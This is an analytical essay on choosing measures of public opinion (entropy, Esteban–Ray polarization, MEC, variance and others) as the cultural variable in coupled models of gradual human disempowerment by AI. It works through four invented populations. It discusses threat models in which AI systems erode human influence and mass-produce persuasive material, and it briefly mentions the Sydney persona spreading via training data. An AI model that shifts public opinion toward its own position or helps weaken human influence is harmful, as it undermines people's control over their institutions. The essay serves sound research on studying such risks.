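# Choosing a measure of public opinion for models of disempowerment: diversity, polarization or alignment with a dominant source

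## What a disempowerment model needs from a measure of opinion

Public opinion is the distribution of views across a population, and a mathematical model can use it only after someone has reduced it to one or a few numbers. Some measures track how varied people's views are, some how sharply people divide into camps, and some how close people are to the position of a powerful source. The choice matters for research on AI and human disempowerment, where opinion is one step in a longer process. This research asks whether AI could erode human influence over the economy, the state and culture together, with each loss making the others worse. Disempowerment here means losing influence, not material welfare, so people could be disempowered while growing richer.

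### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have on the whole served people fairly well because they needed people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms therefore mostly make things that humans want, and they employ humans who can then afford to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Oil states may show what happens when governments need people less, since rulers can listen to citizens less where oil revenue replaces their taxes.

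Voting, strikes and boycotts matter in this account too, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the underlying dependence of states and firms on people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen it removed, but AI could remove it. If AI systems do most of the work, and taxes on AI profits fund a state with automated security forces, then states and firms have less incentive to look after people. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms and governments that keep humans involved lose ground to those that don't.

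Culture is the hardest of the three systems to define. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for beliefs, practices, values and all forms of art and media, and they treat each idea or custom as a variant that spreads or dies out. Until now every variant has needed human hosts, which gave people some protection. A good recipe or a workable way of settling disputes helped the communities that had it, so it spread. A very destructive ideology tended to disappear along with the community that adopted it.

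AI systems already produce songs, pictures and essays, and take part in conversations that shape what people think. Once they also select and pass on material, some variants may succeed because machines process them easily. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example, the volatile persona "Sydney" that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The pattern did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. AI systems could also generate and test persuasive material faster than societies learn to resist it.

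The three systems also act on one another, and an appendix to the paper lists a link in each direction between each pair. Firms buy advertising and media outlets, and governments set curricula and decide which kinds of expression are legal. In the other direction, public opinion moves votes, and stigma can make it hard for an industry to recruit. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these links carry influence whether or not it serves people, so a loss in one system can spread to the others. They argue that relying on the systems to check each other only shifts the burden. If a state hands out AI wealth to protect people from a failing labour market, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

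They give no equations for any of this. Their proposed cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content that humans made, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are. These indicators mostly describe what reaches people. To model how voters or consumers will respond, one also needs to know what people end up thinking.

### The objection that the public will react

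Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as a passive onlooker. In his view, people act on their interpretation of a technology as much as on its measurable effects. His standard example is the bank run, in which depositors who believe that a sound bank will fail make it fail. Beliefs about AI could likewise organise people for or against it. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a resistance movement of those who have lost work or autonomy. Because institutions also differ, he expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths.

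Jedlička cites as precedents the Luddites of 1811–1812, who broke power looms, the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and more recently the screenwriters who struck for rules on AI use. These cases show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance changes the outcome. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

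The charge of passivity is also a little too strong as worded. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and cultural norms against overly autonomous AI, though they expect both to be stopgaps. They don't show that these counterforces are weak, and neither side supplies the magnitudes needed to settle the question. Jedlička asks for futures to be modelled as "branching sociotechnical pathways", with explicit conditions under which each mechanism becomes decisive, and says he has not built a predictive model. A modeller therefore has to specify how culture affects the other two systems, including the direction of the effect, and cannot assume that it runs towards disempowerment.

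### A coupled model with an empty slot

A coupled model is a set of equations in which economic, political and cultural variables each affect how the others change. The smallest version for this problem has three:

$$dE/dt = f(E, P, X)$$

$$dP/dt = g(E, P, X)$$

$$dX/dt = h(E, P, X)$$

Here *E* is human influence over the economy, for instance the share of spending and investment decisions that people make, and *P* is human influence over the state. The left-hand sides are rates of change over time. The functions also depend on AI capability, which is set outside the model. The equations illustrate structure and make no predictions as they stand, because nobody has estimated *f*, *g* and *h*.

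*X* is the empty slot. If *q₁* to *q₅* are the fractions of people who hold each of five possible positions on an issue, then

$$X = \phi(q_1, q_2, q_3, q_4, q_5)$$

and choosing a measure of opinion means choosing the function *φ*. It has to be chosen before anyone can sensibly argue about the links.

Suppose, for example, that *X* is the closeness of public opinion to the position of the AI industry. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a fall in *E* leaves AI firms with more money relative to everyone else, they buy more media, and *X* rises. Politicians then allow more automation of government, so *P* falls. A state that answers less to people does less to protect their place in the economy, so *E* falls again and the loop reinforces itself. In Jedlička's account, people lose their jobs when *E* falls, they turn against the industry, and *X* falls. Politicians respond with restrictions,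 and *E* recovers somewhat. In this example, the two accounts differ only in the sign of the effect of *E* on *X*, which one could try to measure.

If *X* were a diversity score instead, it could fall because people had rallied to the industry or because they had united against it. The same fall would accompany opposite political responses, so the link from *X* to *P* would have no fixed sign.

### Existing models

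As of October 2026 there appears to be no published model that fills in all three equations and fits them to data. The nearest candidate comes from Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, who reports simulating mechanisms that operate across economic, political and cultural systems at once. The appendix has two equations, however, one for the capacity of human institutions to contest AI decisions and one for the share of decisions they delegate to AI. With *K* for capacity, *G* for delegation and *U* equal to 1 in years when the capacity goes unused, the first reads, at Sahoo's baseline values,

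$$K_{t+1} = K_t (1 - 0.08\,G_t - 0.09\,U_t)$$

In the second, delegation rises as capacity falls and as AI systems amplify emotionally charged events. That amplification is the closest thing to a cultural variable, but Sahoo treats it as an external input, so changes in the economy or the state cannot affect it.

The two rates come from studies of other subjects, such as outsourcing, prison privatisation and skill loss. At the baseline rates, capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Slower rates lengthen this to 40 to 50 years, and faster ones shorten it to 8 to 12. The endpoint is the same each time, which Sahoo counts as a sign of robustness, but this seems to be a property of the equation. Nothing in the equation can raise *K*, so capacity shrinks towards zero for as long as institutions keep delegating, whatever the rates. Jedlička's complaint therefore applies here,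 because a model with no term that restores capacity cannot test whether capacity would recover. Sahoo also reports a package of reforms under which capacity does recover, so the simulation presumably contains terms that the appendix leaves out.

The only empirical check is a single case, US federal spending on prevention. By Sahoo's count, this spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 in constant dollars. Sahoo puts the 2007 figure at about 86% of total federal spending, which cannot be right because the budget was well over $2 trillion; perhaps the 86% is a share of prevention and crisis spending combined. The series provides little evidence about delegation to AI because most of it predates the systems in question. Sahoo lists the single case and the uncertain parameters among the limitations.

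Other researchers have modelled parts of the problem. In *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, Bisin and Verdier (2024) model how the cultural traits of elites and civil society evolve together with the institutions that divide power between them. Culture and institutions can amplify or dampen each other. Their model is a respectable precedent for linking culture and the state. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) treats state and society as two competing variables. *Self-organized Collapse of Societies* (2025) models a cycle that does not involve AI. Economic growth produces very unequal wealth, dissatisfaction spreads until unrest destroys some of that wealth, and the cycle starts again, on time scales that compare well with historical data.

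*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does include AI. Its three variables are human cognition, data quality and model capability, and in its simulation growing reliance on AI tips the system into a state of low diversity. But the model has no economy or government, so it can't be used to study how low diversity would affect either.

### Order parameters

Physicists face the same problem of reducing many individual states to one number, and their term for a successful solution is useful here. An order parameter is a number, computed from many individual states, that tells which collective state the system is in. The textbook case is magnetization. In the simplest model of a magnet, the Ising model, each atom points either up (+1) or down (−1), and magnetization is the average:

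$$m = (s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N)/N$$

In hot iron, about as many atoms point up as down, so *m* is close to 0. Below about 770 °C, neighbouring atoms line up, and within an aligned region *m* moves away from 0 towards +1 or −1. If 900 atoms out of 1,000 point up, *m* is 0.8. The value of *m* alone is enough to tell the magnetic state from the non-magnetic one.

Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review decades of models that code a person's Yes or No opinion as +1 or −1, the same values used for atoms. A referendum won by 90 to 10 therefore gives an average of 0.8. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025) gives a more political example, in which the order parameter is the allegiance of an empire's provinces to its centre and separates a loyal phase from a dissenting one.

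The analogy with magnets is limited because it matters which opinion people share. Without an outside magnetic field, a bar whose atoms all point down is just as good a magnet as one whose atoms all point up, so a physicist may ignore the sign, but a public united against a law is not interchangeable with one united behind it. Starnini and colleagues allow for this by noting that one opinion may have a special status, for instance as the status quo. The same asymmetry can come from a dominant source, meaning one broadcaster, platform or AI system from which a large part of the population takes information or advice.

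### The candidates and the two tests

The candidates for the slot belong to three families:

- Diversity measures, such as opinion entropy and the share of people holding the commonest view, describe how evenly a population spreads over the available positions.
- Polarization measures, of which the Esteban–Ray index is the best known, grow when people form large groups that are alike inside and far from each other.
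- Alignment measures describe how close people are to the position of a dominant source, which is not yet to say that the source moved them there.

A candidate measure *X* has to pass two tests. First, it must affect the outcome, meaning that if only *X* changes while the economy and the state stay as they are, *P* or *E* must start to change differently. (This leaves open in what sense an aggregate can cause anything, when only individuals vote and buy.) Second, it must be possible to estimate *X* often and precisely enough to see it move, using data that exist or that someone could collect. The obvious sources are surveys, platform data and AI chat logs. A measure can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a diversity score is easy to compute from almost any survey but may have no bearing on what a parliament does, while the influence of one AI system on people's beliefs could matter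 a great deal but be very hard to isolate.

### Four test populations

The measures are easier to compare on small invented populations than on real ones. Each population here has 100 people, who respond to a statement such as "Government should hand more decisions to AI systems" with one of the usual five survey answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Surveys often code these answers from −2 to +2; adding 2 and dividing by 4 gives positions at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The dominant source is at 1. The even spacing is an assumption, since the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

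| Population | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two camps | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| With the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Against the source | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Two camps" is roughly the society that Jedlička fears, with loyalists at one end and resisters at the other. "With the source" is where opinion would end up if people came to share the view of the system that advises them. "Against the source" is its exact mirror image, so any measure that doesn't depend on which end of the scale people occupy must give these two publics the same value, even though a referendum on the statement would pass overwhelmingly in one and fail in the other.

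## Measuring diversity, consensus and polarization

Diversity, consensus and polarization are easy to confuse because when everybody agrees, diversity and polarization are zero and consensus is complete, but they differ once people disagree. A public spread evenly over five answers is as diverse as possible, yet most people would call a public split into two opposite halves more polarized. All the measures use the fractions *q₁* to *q₅* of people who hold each position. They differ in their formulas and in whether they also use the distances between positions.

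### Entropy and the effective number of opinions

Entropy comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where it measures how unpredictable a message is. For opinions, it measures how hard it is to guess the position of a person picked at random. With *n* possible positions, the formula is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k \ln q_k$$

where ln is the natural logarithm and a position that nobody holds adds nothing. Dividing by ln *n* turns the result into a share of its maximum.

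In Spread, every fraction is 0.2 and ln 0.2 is −1.609, so each position adds 0.322. The five add up to 1.609, which is ln 5, so *H* is 1.00. In Two camps, each half adds 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347. The sum is 0.693, and dividing by 1.609 gives 0.43. In With the source, the 90 people add 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.095 and the other ten add 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. The sum is 0.325, and dividing by 1.609 gives 0.20. Against the source has the same two fractions, so its entropy is also 0.20.

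A score of 0.43 means little by itself. It also depends on the questionnaire, since the same even split between two extremes would score 0.29 on a scale with eleven answers. Researchers therefore often report an effective number of opinions, meaning the number of equally common opinions that would be just as diverse. Starnini and colleagues borrow the formula from political scientists, who use it to count parties in proportion to their votes:

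$$N = \frac{1}{q_1^2 + q_2^2 + \dots + q_n^2}$$

This gives 5 for Spread, 2 for Two camps and 1/0.82 = 1.22 for the two lopsided publics. *N* is closely related to entropy but is not an exact conversion of it. The exact conversion, *e* raised to the power of the undivided entropy, gives 5, 2 and 1.38.

The two numbers differ because entropy is more sensitive to rare positions. If the ten people in "With the source" who don't hold the majority view were split 4, 3, 2 and 1 across the other four answers, entropy would rise by well over a third, from 0.20 to 0.28, while *N* would rise only from 1.22 to 1.23. A modeller who worries about minority views disappearing may want that sensitivity, although rare positions are also the ones that a survey of ordinary size measures least accurately.

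Starnini and colleagues mention work that uses entropy as an order parameter for the change from an opinion distribution with one peak to one with two. A coupled model needs a measure that can fill this kind of role.

### Fractionalization and the largest share

The fractionalization index is the chance that two people picked at random hold different positions:

$$F = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k(1-q_k)$$

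(This allows for picking the same person twice, which hardly matters in a large population.) In Two camps, the chance that both people come from the same camp is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so *F* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. *F* is 0.80 for Spread and 0.18 for the other two. The index and the effective number of opinions can be calculated from each other, since *N* = 1/(1 − *F*). Economists mostly apply the index to ethnic and religious groups. Ray's lecture slides, *Inequality and Conflict*, list research on growth, governance, public goods and conflict among its uses.

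The largest share, *S*, is simpler still. It is the biggest of the fractions: 0.20 for Spread, 0.50 for Two camps and 0.90 for the two lopsided publics. With only two possible opinions, coded as +1 and −1, it is tied to the average opinion *m* that plays the part of magnetization:

$$S = \frac{1 + |m|}{2}$$

*S* is therefore 0.9 after a 90-to-10 referendum, whichever side won. People who simulate the effect of mass media like *S* because it is easy to interpret.

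With three or more positions, the largest share becomes a less obvious measure of consensus. Starnini and colleagues compare a public in which 85% say No and 15% say Yes with one in which 80% are neutral, 10% say No and 10% say Yes. The largest share is higher in the first public, but opinions are closer together in the second. The standard deviation, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.71 in the first and 0.45 in the second. They conclude that "most consensual" has no unique meaning without a further criterion.

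That further criterion is usually distance, which does not affect entropy, fractionalization or the largest share. If the two groups in Two camps moved from opposite ends of the scale to "neutral" and "agree", *H* would still be 0.43, *F* 0.50 and *S* 0.50, although their disagreement would have nearly disappeared. Leaving out distance is appropriate when positions have no order, as with languages or a choice among five parties, but for answers on an agreement scale it omits most of what people mean by polarization.

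### The Esteban–Ray index

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed their index in 1994, with social tension and revolt in mind. It combines two feelings. *Identification* is the sense of belonging to a group of like-minded people, and it grows with the size of the group. *Alienation* is the sense of being far from somebody else, and it grows with the distance between their positions. They multiply identification by alienation to get the antagonism one person feels towards another, then add this up over all pairs of people.

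For positions *x* between 0 and 1, the index is

$$ER = 2^{1+\alpha}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i^{\,1+\alpha}\, q_j\, |x_i - x_j|$$

The exponent *α* sets how strongly group size counts, and the factor in front scales the maximum to 1. With *α* = 1, the double sum is an average over the population, in which each person's value is the share of people who hold the same position multiplied by that person's average distance from everybody.

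In Two camps, each person shares a position with half the public and is on average 0.5 away from everyone (0 from one half, 1 from the other). The product is 0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives an ER of 1.00. In Spread, each person shares a position with a fifth of the public. The average distance across all five positions is 0.4, so the product is 0.08 and ER is 0.32. In With the source, a member of the majority shares a position with 0.9 of the public and is on average 0.025 away from everyone. A member of the minority shares a position with 0.1 of the public and is on average 0.225 away. Both products are 0.0225, so ER is 0.09, the same as in Against the source.

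| Measure | Spread | Two camps | With the source | Against the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, *H* | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number, *N* | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Fractionalization, *F* | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Largest share, *S* | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Esteban–Ray, *α* = 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Entropy falls and ER rises when an evenly spread public splits into two camps, and both fall if one camp then wins over the other. A modeller who replaces one measure with the other may therefore have to reverse the sign of a link in the model, or may find that neither sign works for both changes.

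The last two columns are identical in every row. Entropy, fractionalization and the largest share stay the same however the five fractions are shuffled among the five answers. ER also depends on the distances, which most shuffles change but reversing the scale does not. So none of these measures depends on which position has won.

### The exponent

With *α* = 0, group size loses its special weight and ER becomes the average distance between two random people, scaled to a maximum of 1. Starnini and colleagues point out that this version needs no average opinion, only a distance between any two opinions, so it also works for opinions in the form of text. It is close to the Gini index of inequality, however, and Esteban and Ray wanted something else. They set out three requirements, or axioms:

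- Polarization should rise when two small, neighbouring groups far from a large one merge at the midpoint between them.
- It should rise when a middle group moves away from the larger of two outer groups and towards the smaller one, which it was already nearer to.
- It should rise when people leave the centre in equal numbers for the two extremes.

The merger requirement distinguishes polarization from dispersion. Suppose 60 people are at 0, 20 at 0.75 and 20 at 1, and the last two groups merge at 0.875. With *α* = 1, ER rises from 0.69 to 0.84 because 40 people now form one bloc. With *α* = 0, ER falls from 0.88 to 0.84, and variance and entropy also fall. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) proves that, for indices built from identification and alienation in this way, the merger requirement holds exactly when *α* is above 0.

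The value of *α* also cannot exceed about 1.6. Above that, the measure fails the requirement about people leaving the centre, because breaking up a large central group removes more identification than the extremes gain. In a later version of the theory for continuous distributions such as income, with somewhat different axioms, Ray gives a range of 0.25 to 1 for *α*.

One more axiom picks a single value from that range. Ray's setting has three groups in a row at equal distances *a*: a handful of people *r* at one end, a large group *p* in the middle, and a group *q*, only slightly smaller than *p*, at the other end. The axiom requires that polarization should not fall when a few people move from *r* to *q*. The reason it settles the exponent is easiest to see with groups concentrated at single points. When *r* is tiny, moving a small fraction *δ* of the population changes the sum in the ER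 formula by about

$$\delta\, a\, q^{\alpha}\,\big[(1+\alpha)\,p - 2q\big]$$

The term with *p* is a gain, since the group facing *p* has grown. The term with 2*q* is a loss, since the people who moved were 2*a* away from *q* and have now joined it. Their distance from *p* is still *a*, so it cancels. Because *p* can exceed *q* by an arbitrarily small amount, the bracket is guaranteed to be non-negative only if 1 + *α* is at least 2. So *α* must be at least 1, and the other axioms allow no more than 1.

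The result doesn't fully settle which exponent to use. In the original version, where the ceiling is 1.6, the same calculation would allow any exponent from 1 to 1.6. The extra axiom also rests on an intuition about a rather special case, and anyone who doesn't share it can keep a lower exponent. Among the test populations, the choice noticeably affects only Spread. Its score is 0.80 × 0.4^*α*, which is 0.80 at exponent 0, 0.38 at 0.8, 0.32 at 1 and 0.18 at 1.6. Two camps scores 1.00 at every exponent.

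For groups without a meaningful order, Ray sets the distance between any two different groups to 1. With *α* = 1, each group then contributes *q*²(1 − *q*) to the sum in ER, compared with *q*(1 − *q*) in fractionalization. The extra factor of *q* is the only difference, and it makes ER highest when there are two equal groups rather than many small ones.

### Where the index misbehaves

ER treats people as one group only if they give exactly the same answer, so it is sensitive to small changes in people's answers and to the answer scale. Suppose that a survey offers eleven answers instead of five, and that each half of Two camps divides evenly between the last two answers on its side, which puts 25 people at each of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. A chart would still show two camps, but ER with exponent 1 drops from 1.00 to 0.475, while the scaled standard deviation falls only to 0.91. Values of ER are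 comparable across surveys only if the surveys use the same answer scale or the researcher first merges the answers into the same bins.

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show a related problem. They start with equal groups at the centre and at both extremes, then move the people in the centre to positions very close to the extremes. Polarization should rise because the middle is now empty, but ER ranks the original society as more polarized for any exponent of 0.3 or above, including the standard value of 1. In another example, ER ranks a society with two tight clusters and no middle too low for exponents above 0.5.

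Their remedy is to let alienation grow faster than distance, for instance with its square. Esteban and Ray had seemed to rule this out by proving that only their own formula satisfies the axioms. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol trace that result to the assumption that groups can be arbitrarily small, even smaller than one person. Without it, the axioms allow many other functions of distance. With squared distance, the society without a middle in the three-group example ranks as more polarized for every exponent up to 1.6. But the squared index would still depend on the answer scale, falling to 0.41 in the eleven-answer version of Two camps.

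### Rival measures of polarization

Variance is the oldest rival and still a common one. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and Starnini and colleagues take its square root and scale the result so that two equal camps at the extremes score 1:

$$SD = 2\sqrt{\sum_k q_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here *x̄* is the mean, and positions again run from 0 to 1. In Spread the mean is 0.5 and the average squared distance is 0.125, which gives a value of 0.71. In With the source the value is 0.15. Variance depends on how far apart people's positions are and changes little when people shift slightly. Forming groups does not in itself raise it, which is why it falls in the merger example.

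Other researchers look at the shape of the distribution. The bimodality coefficient, a statistic that tends to be high when a distribution has two peaks, combines skewness *γ* (how lopsided the distribution is) with kurtosis *κ* (how much it owes to values far from the mean):

$$\beta = \frac{\gamma^2 + 1}{\kappa}$$

*How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) compares two groups of six people. In the first, opinions are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and in the second, three people are at −0.5 and three at 0.5. The first group has the larger spread (its squared deviations sum to 2.8, compared with 1.5 for the second), but its bimodality coefficient is only 0.58, compared with 1 for the second. A bell curve has a coefficient of about 1/3, which the paper uses as the threshold for calling opinions polarized.

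The coefficient equals 1, its maximum, whenever people occupy exactly two positions, however close together the positions are and however unequal the numbers. In the With the source population, for example, the squared skewness is 7.11 and the kurtosis is 8.11, so the coefficient is (7.11 + 1)/8.11 = 1. A public in which 90 people strongly agree and ten merely agree also counts as maximally polarized, the same as Two camps. The coefficient is therefore nearly useless on its own for a five-point survey question, where near-consensus often leaves only two or three answers in use.

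The political scientist Cees van der Eijk designed his agreement index for ordered answer scales. It does not average the answers, because the mean of "agree" and "strongly agree" is not an answer anybody could give. The calculation splits a distribution into layers so that, within each layer, every answer in use has the same number of people. A layer scores high if the answers in use are few and next to each other, and low if unused answers separate them. The index is the average score of the layers, weighted by the number of people in each. It runs from −1, for half the people at each end, through 0, for an even spread, to 1, for complete agreement, so a lower index means more polarization. In the "With the source" distribution, ten people at "agree" and ten at "strongly agree" form a layer that scores 0.75, and the remaining 80 people form one that scores 1, so the index is 0.95.

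The most recent rival is Minimal Effort to Consensus, or MEC. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, define polarization as resistance to agreement, meaning the least total movement that would bring everyone to one position:

$$MEC = \min_{y} \sum_k q_k^{\,\alpha}\, |x_k - y|^{\beta}$$

The position *y* is the meeting point, and the minimum is over all possible meeting points. The exponent *β* is unrelated to the bimodality coefficient. In the simplest version both exponents are 1, and the median is the meeting point that requires the least total movement. For Spread the median is 0.5, and people have to move 0.3 on average to reach it. For Two camps the average movement is 0.5, the highest possible. Aranda and colleagues prove that in this version the effort to reach consensus and the effort to reach two equal extreme camps always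 add up to 0.5, so Spread is 0.2 away from Two camps.

Raising *α* above 1 gives large groups extra weight, as in ER, and raising *β* above 1 gives long moves disproportionate weight. MEC satisfies all three of the original Esteban–Ray axioms when *α* is above 1, but when *α* = 1 it fails the merger requirement, as variance does.

| Measure | Spread | Two camps | With the source | Against the source |
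|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled standard deviation | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Van der Eijk's agreement (high = agreement) | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MEC, exponents 1 and 1, as a share of its maximum | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MEC, exponents 2 and 1.15, as a share of its maximum | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

One advantage of MEC for studying dominant sources is that the calculation also gives the meeting point that takes the least effort to reach. That point is 1 for With the source and 0 for Against the source, so it distinguishes the two publics even though their MEC values are equal. The advantage is modest, because in the simplest version the point is the median, which anyone can compute without MEC.

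Giving large groups extra weight could also mislead a modeller, because a growing radical fringe would at first look like falling polarization. Aranda and colleagues take 40 people at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75 and set both exponents to 2. If one person moves from 0.75 to the extreme at 1, MEC falls from 276.9 to 274.2 (on counts of people, not fractions). It stays below its starting value until about 17 people have moved, and it reaches 461.5 once all 60 have. Aranda and colleagues regard the early dip as reasonable because the main bloc has weakened and the fringe is too small to matter. But in a model where polarization feeds back into politics, the dip could temporarily push the whole system in the wrong direction.

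### The expert benchmark

The word "polarization" has no official meaning for cases between full agreement and two equal extreme camps, so no calculation can establish which of these rankings is right. Aranda and colleagues instead test the measures against expert ratings. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima collected these ratings by asking sixty researchers who study polarization to rate fifteen invented opinion charts from 0 (not polarized) to 100 (maximally polarized).

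They compare rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Fifteen charts make 105 pairs.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| MEC, exponents 2 and 1.15 | about 0.89 |
| Esteban–Ray, *α* = 0.8 | about 0.89 |
| MEC, exponents 1 and 1 | 0.77 |
| Van der Eijk's index | 0.67 |
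| Esteban–Ray, *α* = 1.6 | 0.52 |

Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.89 means that a measure ranks roughly 99 of the 105 pairs the same way as the experts, and 0.52 means about 80. The exponent therefore matters more than the choice between ER and MEC. Experts seem to give some weight to group size, but much less than the highest exponent the axioms allow would give it. An exponent of 0.8 fits their ratings best, rather than the 1 that Ray's extra axiom requires, although the two values give fairly similar results on the test populations.

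The tie for first place slightly overstates MEC's performance, because Aranda and colleagues chose its two exponents to best fit these same fifteen charts, while ER has only one exponent to adjust. A fair comparison would need new charts. Fitting closely to so few cases has already caused a problem once. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima derived their own index from the ratings, and Aranda and colleagues point out that it is zero whenever one side of the scale is empty. A public with 10% neutral, 40% agreeing and 50% strongly agreeing therefore gets the same polarization score as a unanimous one.

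Aranda and colleagues also compared the measures on all 4,598,126 ways of distributing 100 people over five answers, which include the four test populations. Measures of dispersion mostly agree with one another. For example, MEC with exponents 1 and 2, which is the variance, has a correlation of 0.92 with an index of disagreement that Tastle and Wierman derived from information theory. ER with exponent 1.6 correlates weakly with the other measures, below 0.4 in most cases. Every measure in the comparison gives mirror-image distributions the same score, so Aranda and colleagues kept only one of each pair to halve the computing.

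The benchmark is good evidence about what specialists mean by polarization, but it provides no evidence about whether a political or economic outcome depends on polarization in that sense.

### Why variance vanishes in averaging models

A measure can also fail because of the model it is used with. In the DeGroot model, one of the earliest models of how opinions spread, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with the average opinion of their contacts. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, opinions normally converge to a single value, so their variance shrinks to zero. Musco and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the widespread belief that polarization is rising, and they propose changing the measure instead of the model.

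The two-camp example shows how the answer depends on the choice of measure. Suppose everybody in each round gives 90% weight to the average of their own camp and 10% to the average of the other. The camps move from 0 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.9, then to 0.18 and 0.82, and the gap shrinks by a fifth each time. After ten rounds, the gap is 0.11, variance has dropped from 0.25 to 0.003, and ER, which is proportional to the gap here, has dropped from 1.00 to 0.11. The bimodality coefficient is 1.00 in every round because there are always two groups of equal size.

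The general argument has the same structure. One can write the deviations from the average opinion as a sum of fixed patterns over the network, each of which shrinks by its own factor per round:

$$z_i(t) - \bar{z}(t) = c_2\lambda_2^t v_{2,i} + c_3\lambda_3^t v_{3,i} + \dots$$

The left-hand side is person *i*'s distance from the average after *t* rounds. The patterns *v* and the factors *λ* depend only on who listens to whom, and the constants *c* depend on the starting opinions. Every factor is smaller than 1 in size, so variance goes to zero. The pattern with the largest factor, *v₂*, dies out most slowly and eventually dominates the rest. It usually separates the parts of the network that are most weakly connected to each other. A standardized measure divides the deviations by their overall size, so the shrinking cancels out and the shape of *v₂* remains.

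Musco and colleagues ran the model from random starting opinions on the Facebook networks of 100 American colleges. The bimodality coefficient rose in all but five networks, from about 1/3 to a median of 0.92. They also measured local agreement, the average share of a person's contacts who are on the same side of the overall mean as that person. It started near one half and reached a median of 0.95. Measuring local agreement requires data on who is connected to whom, which ordinary surveys don't collect.

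These results show that averaging sorts people into sides, but the sides may be very close together. After ten rounds in the two-camp example, everybody would answer "neutral" on a survey with five options. Musco and colleagues cite evidence that people's sense of living in a polarized society is more closely related to the existence of groups than to the size of their differences. If an outcome depends on that sense, a standardized measure may be the better variable. If it depends on how far apart people's demands are, the fall in variance is correct. Musco and colleagues also define their class of measures so that reversing every opinion changes nothing. These measures therefore cannot show which side is winning, a limitation that is deliberate here but accidental in the other measures.

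Variance is a sensible measure when the model includes forces other than averaging. Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *SimPol*, use a version of it in simulations of 23 European countries. Their simulated people try both to agree with their contacts and to keep their own beliefs consistent. The links between beliefs come from the European Social Survey. When consistency mattered a lot and contacts mattered little, variance grew instead of vanishing, and it ended higher in Western than in Eastern Europe.

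### Dislike of the other camp

Every measure so far uses answers to a single question about an issue. Affective polarization instead means that people like their own political camp and dislike the other one. Starnini and colleagues stress that it rests on political or social identity, not directly on the content of people's opinions. Two countries could both have the Two camps distribution, and hence the same ER, even if opponents trust each other in one country and refuse to work together in the other.

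In the Esteban–Ray index, alienation is the distance between two answers, and antagonism is that distance multiplied by a function of group size. Despite their names, neither measures how respondents say they feel. The index assumes that hostility grows with distance and with the size of one's own group, which may be true in some countries and not in others. People can disagree widely without hating each other, and they can detest a rival party whose policies are close to their own.

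Researchers usually measure affective polarization by asking survey respondents to rate parties or their supporters on a scale from cold to warm. If respondents give their own side 80 out of 100 on average and the other side 30, the gap is 50 points. Data on their views about issues such as AI or taxes can't replace these ratings.

Even measuring how opinions relate to party membership requires an extra question. In Spread, 20 people hold each position. They might belong to two parties that both spread evenly over the scale, each with an average position of 0.5. Or everyone below the midpoint might belong to one party and everyone above it to the other, with the neutral people divided equally, giving party averages of 0.2 and 0.8. Entropy, ER and variance are the same in both cases, but in the second a dispute over AI would also be a dispute between parties. A coupled model in which hostility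 between parties affects how the state works would therefore need a separate variable for that hostility, with its own data.

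## Measuring alignment with a source and its influence

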